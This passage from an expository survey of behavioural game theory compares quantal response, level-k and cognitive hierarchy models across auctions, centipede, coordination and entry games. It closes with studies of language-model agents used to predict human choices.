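Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, reply that Ivanov and colleagues misused the theory and that models based on beliefs are compatible with some of their observations. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) reply in more detail in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*. They ran the experiment again and also found little change between the two parts, but argue that overbidding in this auction loses bidders very little money. If the opponent bids their own number, a bidder who bids above their own number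 does just as well as one who bids it, because the winner never pays more than the prize is worth.

Overbidding against one's own overbids loses only a little money. A level-1 bidder who repeats the same bids in the second part gives up about $1.50 over the 11 auctions, or 14 cents per auction. The people who overbid in both parts of Ivanov and colleagues' main treatment gave up about $2.80 on average. Quantal response, unlike exact best response, doesn't require people to correct a 14-cent mistake. Camerer and colleagues fitted QRE to the first part, allowing precision to vary between people, and used the estimates to forecast the second. The model correctly predicted little change, and it fitted better when they added level-k, cognitive hierarchy or cursed beliefs.

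This reply supports a combination of noise and limited reasoning, but the exact level-k model still fails. There is also evidence that people struggle with the reasoning even without an opponent. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) studied a problem in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. In the usual version, the company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer, and the owner accepts any offer that covers its value. Every positive offer loses money on average. For example, an offer of 60 buys a company worth, on average, 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, a loss of 15. The curse persisted in a version with only one person making decisions.

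Experiments that made it easier to think about what winning implies reduced the winner's curse. Moser attributes a substantial part of the curse to mistakes in reasoning about events that have not happened yet. In *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* (Levin, Peck and Ivanov, 2015), people corrected for the curse better when a falling price clock gave them a hint that a bid matters only if it is the highest, and people with better reasoning skills corrected for it more. Neither QRE nor level-k includes mistakes in reasoning about future events.

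### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two growing piles of money, which ends the game, or pass. McKelvey and Palfrey ran the best-known experiment in 1992. In their four-move version, the first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 cents for the other player. Each pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the next move.

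| If someone takes at | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (Player 1) | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Move 2 (Player 2) | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Move 3 (Player 1) | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Move 4 (Player 2) | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 4, Player 2 prefers $3.20 to $1.60 and takes. Player 1 foresees this at move 3 and takes $1.60 instead of ending up with $0.80. Player 2 therefore takes at move 2, and Player 1 takes at move 1. Player 1 takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn at least four times as much if they passed until move 3.

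In 662 games, including six-move games and games with higher stakes, the first player took immediately only 37 times. In the four-move game with the payoffs above, the share who took rose from 7% at the first move to 75% at the last. Because a quarter of last movers passed up $3.20, passing was worthwhile for everyone else. A Player 1 who passed at move 3 could expect about $2.18, compared with $1.60 from taking.

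McKelvey and Palfrey first explained this by assuming that about 5% of people are altruists who always pass. Selfish players may then pass early because they hope they have met an altruist or want to look like one. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), they showed that errors could account for the same behaviour without altruists. Agent QRE, their extension of QRE to successive moves, treats each move as if a separate agent made it. Each agent makes a logit choice, given that the agents at all later moves, including those who represent the same player, will also make errors.

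In the centipede game, a researcher can solve this model backwards. The λ that best fits the four-move data is about 1.7 per dollar.

1. At move 4, taking earns Player 2 $1.60 more than passing, so Player 2 takes 94% of the time.
2. At move 3, passing earns Player 1 $6.40 if Player 2 then makes an error, and $0.80 otherwise. The average is $1.15, compared with $1.60 from taking, so Player 1 takes 68% of the time.
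3. At move 2, passing is worth $1.25 to Player 2 and taking is worth $0.80, so Player 2 takes 32% of the time.
4. At move 1, passing is worth $1.06 to Player 1 and taking is worth $0.40, so Player 1 takes 25% of the time.

A small chance of error at the end thus makes passing the better choice at the beginning.

Level-k models explain early passing differently. Suppose level 0 takes half the time at every move. A level-1 Player 1 then always passes, because passing at move 3 is worth $3.60 on average if the partner passes half the time at move 4. A level-2 Player 1 expects a level-1 partner to take at move 4, so takes at move 3. A level-3 Player 2 takes at move 2, and only a level-4 Player 1 takes immediately. Each extra level adds about one step of backward induction. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players also learn from each pass that their partner is less likely to be level 0.

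| Share who take | Observed | Agent QRE, λ = 1.7 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| Move 2 | 38% | 32% | 11% |
| Move 3 | 65% | 68% | 56% |
| Move 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% |

Agent QRE fits better overall, mainly because the hierarchy predicts that only level-0 players will take at move 2. But the comparison favours agent QRE because its λ was estimated from these data, while the hierarchy's τ came from other games. People also played up to ten games with different partners, which gave them time to learn. Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa's 2012 results were more favourable to level-k. It predicted behaviour consistently well in several centipede experiments without assuming any altruists, including experiments with three players and ones in which the total payoff did not grow.

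Agent QRE also mispredicts the effect of higher stakes, as QRE did in matching pennies. When all payoffs were four times as large, the same λ implied that 67% of first movers would take immediately, but only 15% did.

The quantal hierarchy model of Evans and Prokopenko should suit games like the centipede game, because it assumes that a player's capacity for processing information shrinks with each move they look ahead. A simple version of this idea gives mixed results. If precision starts at 1.7 and halves with each move ahead, the predicted share of players who take at move 1 falls from 25% to 7%, which matches the observed share. But the predicted share at move 2 falls from 32% to 11%, further from the observed 38%.

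### Minimum-effort games

In a minimum-effort game, the lowest effort determines what everyone achieves, as when a team can't leave until its last member is ready. In a two-person version, each player chooses an effort between 110 and 170 cents and earns the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost c for each cent of their own effort. If both choose the same effort and c is between 0 and 1, neither can gain by changing, because an extra cent of effort costs c without raising the minimum, while one cent less saves c but lowers the minimum by a full cent. Any common effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium, whether c is 0.25 or 0.75.

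People behave very differently in the two cases. In an experiment Goeree and Holt published in 2005, average effort in the final rounds was about 159 when c was 0.25 and 126 when it was 0.75.

QRE explains this because players are unsure what effort their partner will choose. One more cent of effort pays off only if the partner's effort is higher, so it is worthwhile if

$$\Pr(\text{partner's effort is higher}) > c$$

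A modest chance that the partner will choose high effort is enough to justify more effort when effort costs little, but players need to be fairly sure of their partner when it costs a lot. As in the traveller's dilemma, each player's response then changes what the other expects, which amplifies the effect of the cost. With λ set to 0.12, the value estimated from the traveller's dilemma rather than from this game, QRE predicts average efforts of 153 when effort costs little and 127 when it costs a lot, close to the observed 159 and 126.

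The cognitive hierarchy model does about as well here. A level-1 player assumes that their partner chooses at random, and raises effort until the chance that the partner's effort is higher falls to c, which gives 155 or 125. All higher levels choose the same effort as level 1. With τ = 1.5 and level 0 averaging 140, the predicted averages are 152 and 128. The two models differ mainly in the spread of choices, because the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that over three-quarters of people will choose the same effort.

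Group size also affects coordination, and the cognitive hierarchy model explains why. Camerer and colleagues consider a stag hunt in which each player earns x for certain by staying out. A player who hunts earns 1 if everyone else hunts too and 0 otherwise. With two players, a level-1 player thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the other will hunt, and so hunts if x is below 0.5. With three players, a level-1 player thinks there is a 0.25 chance that both others will hunt, and so hunts only if x is below 0.25. If x is 0.4 and τ is 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of players will hunt in pairs but only 11% in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

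### Market-entry games

In a market-entry game, several firms each decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, so they do best by choosing differently from one another. In Camerer and colleagues' version, each entrant earns 1 if the market has room for every entrant and 0 otherwise, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. The firms can't communicate, so the natural Nash prediction is that they all enter with the same probability, which is about equal to the market's capacity as a share of all firms.

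In experiments, entry rises steadily with capacity even when people have had no chance to learn. When Daniel Kahneman saw this in his pilot experiments, he wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". But compared with the equilibrium, too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

The cognitive hierarchy model accounts for both facts. Level 0 enters half the time. Level 1 expects half the firms to enter, so it enters only if the market has room for more than half. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 20% of firms to enter a market with room for less than half and 80% to enter a larger one, so it enters when capacity is between 20% and 50%, or above 80%. Each level above 0 enters where it thinks lower levels have left room and stays out where it thinks they have overfilled the market. Camerer and colleagues compare this to firms that enter one after another and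 can see who has entered before them.

| Room for, out of 12 firms | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted entrants, τ = 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

These predictions treat the 12 firms as a sample from a large population. The excess entry in small markets and the shortfall in large ones come mostly from level-0 players. The τ of 0.73 fitted to entry games gives almost the same figures. QRE also predicts errors in the same directions, because noise moves each player's chance of entry towards one-half.

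Crawford and colleagues point out that people coordinate better in entry games than the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts. Suppose two firms consider a market with room for one. A lone entrant earns 6, two entrants earn nothing, and staying out earns 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 5/6, and exactly one enters only 28% of the time. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, level-1 and level-2 players enter, but level-3 players expect the market to be crowded and stay out. The entry rate falls to 76%, and exactly one firm enters 36% of the time.

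This improvement comes from the lower entry rate. If firms' levels are independent random draws, the number of entrants varies as much as if every firm entered with 76% probability. It would vary less if the same firms met repeatedly and kept their levels.

In 2011, Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao used a cognitive hierarchy model to study entry into US local telephone markets. They found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors.

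### How the models compare in each class

The table gives the model with the better record in each class, and notes where the evidence is split.

| Game class | Better model | Reason | Is the evidence split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auctions with private values | QRE with risk aversion | People overbid more where it costs less, while level-k bids equal the equilibrium bid or are far too low | Yes: level-k with errors beat QRE without risk aversion on the same data |
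| Common-value auctions | Limited reasoning combined with noise | Level 1 ignores what winning reveals, and noise explains why people rarely correct small losses | Yes: the curse persists against one's own bids and without any opponent |
| Centipede game | Agent QRE | Possible errors at later moves make early passing worthwhile | Yes: level-k also predicts well, and agent QRE fails when stakes rise |
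| Minimum-effort games | QRE or cognitive hierarchy | Both predict that effort falls as its cost rises | Yes: average efforts do not separate the two |
| Market-entry games | Cognitive hierarchy | Higher levels fill the places that lower levels leave | Partly: QRE predicts errors in the same direction, and Nash equilibrium is almost as accurate |

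## Which model best predicts games it has not seen?

A model that works well in auctions can fail in the centipede game, and most comparisons so far rest on a few games that researchers picked to make a point. Someone forecasting play in a new game needs to know which model predicts best across many games when its parameters are estimated from other games.

### Ten data sets in one test

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, including ten of Goeree and Holt's games and the 17 matrix games of Rogers and colleagues. Since λ depends on the unit of payment, they converted all payoffs to expected cents. They left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games because these have too many possible guesses for the computations. Those games produced some of the best evidence for exact level-k reasoning, so leaving them out may have hurt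 the level-k models.

They divided the games at random into ten parts, fitted each model on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test once. They did this for ten random divisions in all. The same person could appear in both the fitted games and the test games, so the test measures how well a model predicts play in new games, not play by new people.

A model's score is the likelihood it gives to the test choices, divided by their likelihood under random choice. Each test part has about 1,390 choices, so even a small improvement per choice produces a very large ratio. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy scored around 10^90, or about 1.16 per choice. In a three-action game, that is like raising the probability of each actual choice from 33% to 39%.

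The models with noise (QRE and noisy introspection) predicted better than the models with levels (level-k and cognitive hierarchy) on about half of the data sets. The level models did better on most of the others and on the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which has both noise and levels, predicted best overall, and on most data sets no other model was significantly better. This suggests that noise and limited reasoning are not two descriptions of the same behaviour, since combining them should then have added little.

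The paper added some random play to the Nash equilibrium predictions, because they would otherwise have scored zero in 82% of the games. Many games have several equilibria. For these, the paper reported both the average score over all equilibria and the score of the equilibrium that fit the test data best, a choice no forecaster could make in advance.

On average, the repaired Nash model predicted worse than all five behavioural models on eight of the ten data sets. Even the hand-picked equilibrium did significantly worse than quantal level-k on six. The estimated share of random play in the Nash forecast was well over half. One of the two data sets where Nash did better came from an experiment with fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students, who may have been unusually good at such games.

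### Fewer parameters, better predictions

The quantal level-k model makes several assumptions that its five parameters do not test. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore scored 29 versions of it, which differ in four respects:

- the highest level that any player reaches
- whether all levels choose with the same precision
- whether players know how precise the lower levels are
- whether players think only about the level just below them or about all lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy

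The table shows some of the results on the pooled data. A one-point difference between two models is a tenfold difference in the likelihood they assign to the test choices.

| Version | Parameters | Score (powers of ten over random choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 ± 1.0 |
| Original quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 ± 0.6 |
| Level-k beliefs, Poisson shares, one λ | 2 | 106.9 ± 0.3 |
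| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson shares, one λ | 2 | 110.5 ± 0.3 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, free shares for levels 0 to 3, one λ | 4 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| Level-k beliefs, levels 0 to 3, players may misjudge others' precision | 7 | 113.5 ± 1.5 |

The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy assigned the unseen choices about 66 times the likelihood that the five-parameter original did. With Poisson shares and one λ, switching from level-k beliefs to hierarchy beliefs multiplied the likelihood of the choices by almost 4,000. This is a little surprising, because level-k and the cognitive hierarchy had scored about the same without quantal response.

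A seven-parameter version scored highest, but its results varied far more from one division of the games to another. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model, which is steadier and easier to interpret. For forecasting a single game, it hardly matters which of the two is used, because both give the average choice about 1.2 times its probability under random guessing. In a three-action game, that means roughly 40% instead of 33%.

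### How many people choose without reasoning about others

Wright and Leyton-Brown also asked which parameter values the pooled data support. For the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, they tried every τ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and computed how probable each value was given the data, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. The probability that τ lies between 0.70 and 0.76 came out above 99%. (The introduction to their preprint still gives an older range, 0.51 to 0.59.)

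This is about half of the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommend. The median estimate was below 1 in eight of the ten data sets, and only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data, the smallest set, came close to 1.5. Most of the games have three actions per player, which makes high levels hard to detect, so Wright and Leyton-Brown repeated the estimate on the four games with more than five actions and found an even lower median of 0.22.

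A τ of 0.73 implies that 48% of people choose at random, which is hard to believe. In the exact cognitive hierarchy, players above level 0 never make mistakes, so the model can explain mistakes only as level-0 play. When the model allows errors at every level, the estimate of τ rises to 1.12, which puts 33% of people at level 0. Quantal level-k gives nearly the same share, 32%, with a 95% range of 29% to 35%. The plain level-k model gives 18%, but its range is 1% to 42%, because its random errors look the same as the choices of random players.

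A third is still a far larger share of non-strategic players than most level-k researchers assume. Stahl and Wilson estimated 0% in 1994 and 17% in 1995, and some studies set the share to zero. A high estimate could reflect some other flaw in the model, although the share stayed high in models with explicit errors. Burchardi and Penczynski, who read players' messages to their teammates, estimated it at between 20% and 42%. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that researchers should take non-strategic play seriously.

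The recommended values for the quantal cognitive hierarchy, λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12, do well on average over 142 games but are not the best for every game. In the lopsided matching pennies game, the model with these values predicts 84% Top and 35% Left, compared with 96% and 16% in Goeree and Holt's experiment. This forecast makes the experiment's 50 choices about 9,000 times as likely as Nash equilibrium does, but the exact hierarchy with τ = 1.5 makes them 93,000 times as likely.

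### Level-0 players who look at the payoffs

If a third of people are at level 0, it matters a great deal what level 0 does. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced random play with simple rules that look at the payoffs but ignore what the other player wants. They added rules until further ones made the predictions worse, which left four. Each rule favours the action that offers

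- the highest possible payoff,
- the best worst case,
- the smallest possible gap between the two players' payoffs, or
- the highest payoff if both players choose the same action (in symmetric games only).

A level-0 player's choice probabilities combine these rules, with estimated weights, and some random choice:

$$\Pr(a) \propto w_0 + \sum_f w_f\, f(a)$$

Here f(a) is 1 if rule f picks only action a and 0 if it does not pick a, and w₀ is the weight on random choice. A rule has no effect in a game where it treats all of a player's actions alike.

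The four rules improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and the quantal cognitive hierarchy. The two models without quantal response improved most, but the quantal cognitive hierarchy remained the best. Wright and Leyton-Brown had chosen the rules based on how well the rules scored on the test games, so some of the gain could come from that selection. To reduce this problem, they also ran an automated search through many more combinations of rules. It ended up with the same four, plus graded versions that take account of how large each payoff is.

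In the lopsided game, only the highest-payoff rule makes a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that random choice has half the total weight and this rule a fifth. Level-0 Row players then choose Top 58% of the time, and the share of level-1 Column players choosing Left falls from 50% to 21%. With the same λ and τ as before, the overall prediction becomes 86% Top and 24% Left, which is closer to what people did.

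The rules do not help predict play in the version where Top-Left pays Row 44 cents. That cell pays the players 44 and 40, the smallest gap in the table, so the fairness rule makes level-0 Row players more likely to choose Top, while the highest-payoff rule makes them more likely to choose Bottom. The fairness rule has by far the largest weight of the four, so overall, level-0 Row players lean towards Top, and level-1 Column players respond by leaning towards Right. In the experiment, 92% of Row players chose Bottom and 80% of Column players chose Left.

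The estimated share of level-0 players also depends heavily on what the researcher assumes such players do. It was 37% with random play and 37% with the four rules, but 65% when the graded versions were included. In the 65% estimate, level 0 includes fairly sensible behaviour, such as choosing the action with the higher payoffs, as well as carelessness.

Chui and colleagues tested a noisy version of these rules on a harder task. People played 24 symmetric games with three actions each. The researchers then rewrote every payoff as a number of units of some good, multiplied by a value per unit, plus a payment. They hid the value per unit from each model and checked how closely the model could recover it from people's choices. Economists do the same when they infer what bidders think a prize is worth.

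| Strategic part | Level-0 part | Typical error in the recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 20% to over 1,000% |
| QRE | none | 10–14% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | random play | 8–193% |
| None | noisy payoff rules | 11–14% |
| QRE | noisy payoff rules | 6–8% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | noisy payoff rules | 5–6% |

The ranges cover five hidden values. When level 0 followed the payoff rules, QRE and the hierarchy did about equally well, so the description of non-strategic players mattered more than the choice between the two families. Random level-0 players did not help, and adding them to QRE made its estimates much worse when the hidden value was small.

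### A ceiling to measure against

A score of 110 powers of ten over random choice doesn't show how much better a model could do. People vary, so even a perfect theory could not predict every choice. Zhu and colleagues, in the published 2025 version of their study, estimated an upper limit with a neural network, a flexible statistical model with no built-in game theory. The network takes the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game and predicts how often people will choose each action. A model's completeness is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model also achieves. With prediction errors E,

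$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{network}}}$$

For example, in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, the mean squared error was 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a model with level-1 reasoning, noise and risk aversion. The model therefore reduced the error of random guessing by 0.0657, which is 82% of the network's reduction of 0.0802. The researchers averaged this percentage with the one calculated the same way for R², a measure of how well the predictions follow the differences between games.

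No model could do much better than the network on these data. Only about 39 people made each choice, so chance alone would produce a squared error of roughly 0.004.

The 93,460 choices came from the 4,673 people who finished, out of 4,900 recruited online. Each played 20 games against changing opponents. A computer generated the payoffs, between 1 and 50 points, so the games were not chosen to favour or disfavour any theory. The 2,416 games are 1,208 different games counted twice, once from each player's side.

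Nash equilibrium's completeness score of 22% overstates its accuracy. In the preprint, the researchers based that score on R² alone, and the model's squared error was 0.1625, almost twice that of random guessing. All of the games have an equilibrium in which both players choose with certainty, so the model forecasts 0% or 100%, which is badly wrong when people split. Random guessing at 50% never misses by more than 50 points.

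The preprint also gives scores for QRE and for models in which players misjudge how noisy their opponents are. The last column of the table shows the scores when a neural network sets the noise separately for each game and the rest of the model stays the same.

| Model (all with noise and risk aversion) | Same noise in every game | Noise varies with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 91% |
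| Level 2 | 79% | 87% |
| Level 2, misjudging opponents' noise | 86% | 96% |
| QRE | 78% | 86% |
| QRE, misjudging opponents' noise | 86% | 95% |

QRE and level 2 perform almost equally well in every comparison, so these data give little reason to prefer one family over the other. Both improved when players could be wrong about their opponents' noise, which relaxes QRE's assumption of correct beliefs, and when noise could depend on the game. The fitted models imply that people think their opponents' choices are much noisier than their own. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for quantal level-k suggested the same.

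A model in which the mix of levels also varied with the game reached 97%, only one point more than the level-2 model with varying noise. The noise in players' own choices mattered most. The level-2 model scored 94% when only that noise varied, but 74% when only players' beliefs about their opponents' noise varied, which was worse than when both were fixed.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the models fitted to the main experiment on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. This is a stricter test than Wright and Leyton-Brown's because both the games and the players were new. Squared errors were 0.168 for Nash equilibrium, 0.020 for level 1 with fixed noise, 0.016 for level 2 and 0.017 for QRE when players could misjudge their opponents' noise, and 0.008 for the model in which everything varied.

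### What makes a game hard

A network that sets the noise for each game predicts well but does not explain why some games are noisier. Zhu and colleagues therefore regressed the fitted noise on many features of the payoff matrix, using a method that drops features that add little. Seven features remained, and their weighted sum is the complexity index.

Games were easiest when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were harder when reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when a player's own payoffs were large or varied widely, and when the player's best payoff exceeded the opponent's best. They were also harder when the player faced trade-offs between columns. For a Row player, the measure of these trade-offs is

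$$\frac{|a-c|}{2} + \frac{|b-d|}{2} - \left|\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{c+d}{2}\right|$$

where a and b are the payoffs from Top against Left and Right, and c and d those from Bottom. If one action is better in both columns, the result is zero, because there is nothing to trade off. For Row in the lopsided game, it is 140 + 20 − 120 = 40 cents.

The index accounts for about a third of the variation in the fitted noise. Its correlation with response times is 0.21, so it explains only about 4% of their variation, though the link also held in the 500 new games that the researchers had not used to build the index. The index is therefore a rough guide to difficulty, and a forecaster can't yet use it to choose λ for a given game.

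The results cover a narrower range than the number of games suggests. Zhu and colleagues included only games with an equilibrium in which both players choose with certainty, which ruled out the lopsided game and every other version of matching pennies. Each player also had only two actions, so it is hard to tell from their choices how many steps they think ahead. Nobody received feedback between games, so the data don't cover practised play. The bonus was at most 50 cents, and choices might be less noisy with more at stake.

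### Language models as stand-ins for players

Some researchers now predict human choices by asking a language model to play the game. *General Social Agents* tested this on 1,500 new games, drawn at random from 883,320 variations on the 11–20 game, with about three people playing each. The agents were copies of GPT-4o with instructions describing different depths of reasoning, in proportions fitted to Arad and Rubinstein's data. They gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium with some random play added, and 1.22 times as much as random guessing. The hierarchy did worse than random guessing. Players could choose from as many as 21 numbers, and with τ = 1.5 a number that only level-0 players pick gets a probability of about 1%. The low τ that Wright and Leyton-Brown found in games with many actions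 would have hurt its predictions less, but the study had no data from these games to fit it.

Language-model agents can predict people's choices accurately without reasoning as people do. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the size and settings of Qwen 2.5 language models in the guessing game and a public goods game. Some settings partly reproduced the spread of human choices, but not the mix of reasoning levels behind it. Each model behaved like a player at one fixed level, which depended on its size. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) got a more human spread by giving a model different personalities, with scores out of five for traits such as risk aversion, trust and strategic sophistication. Those three traits were enough to closely match the choices of 78,657 people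 in ten game roles, and profiles fitted to individuals also predicted their play in games not used in the fitting. The researchers caution that a good fit does not show that the model has captured people's motives or reasoning.
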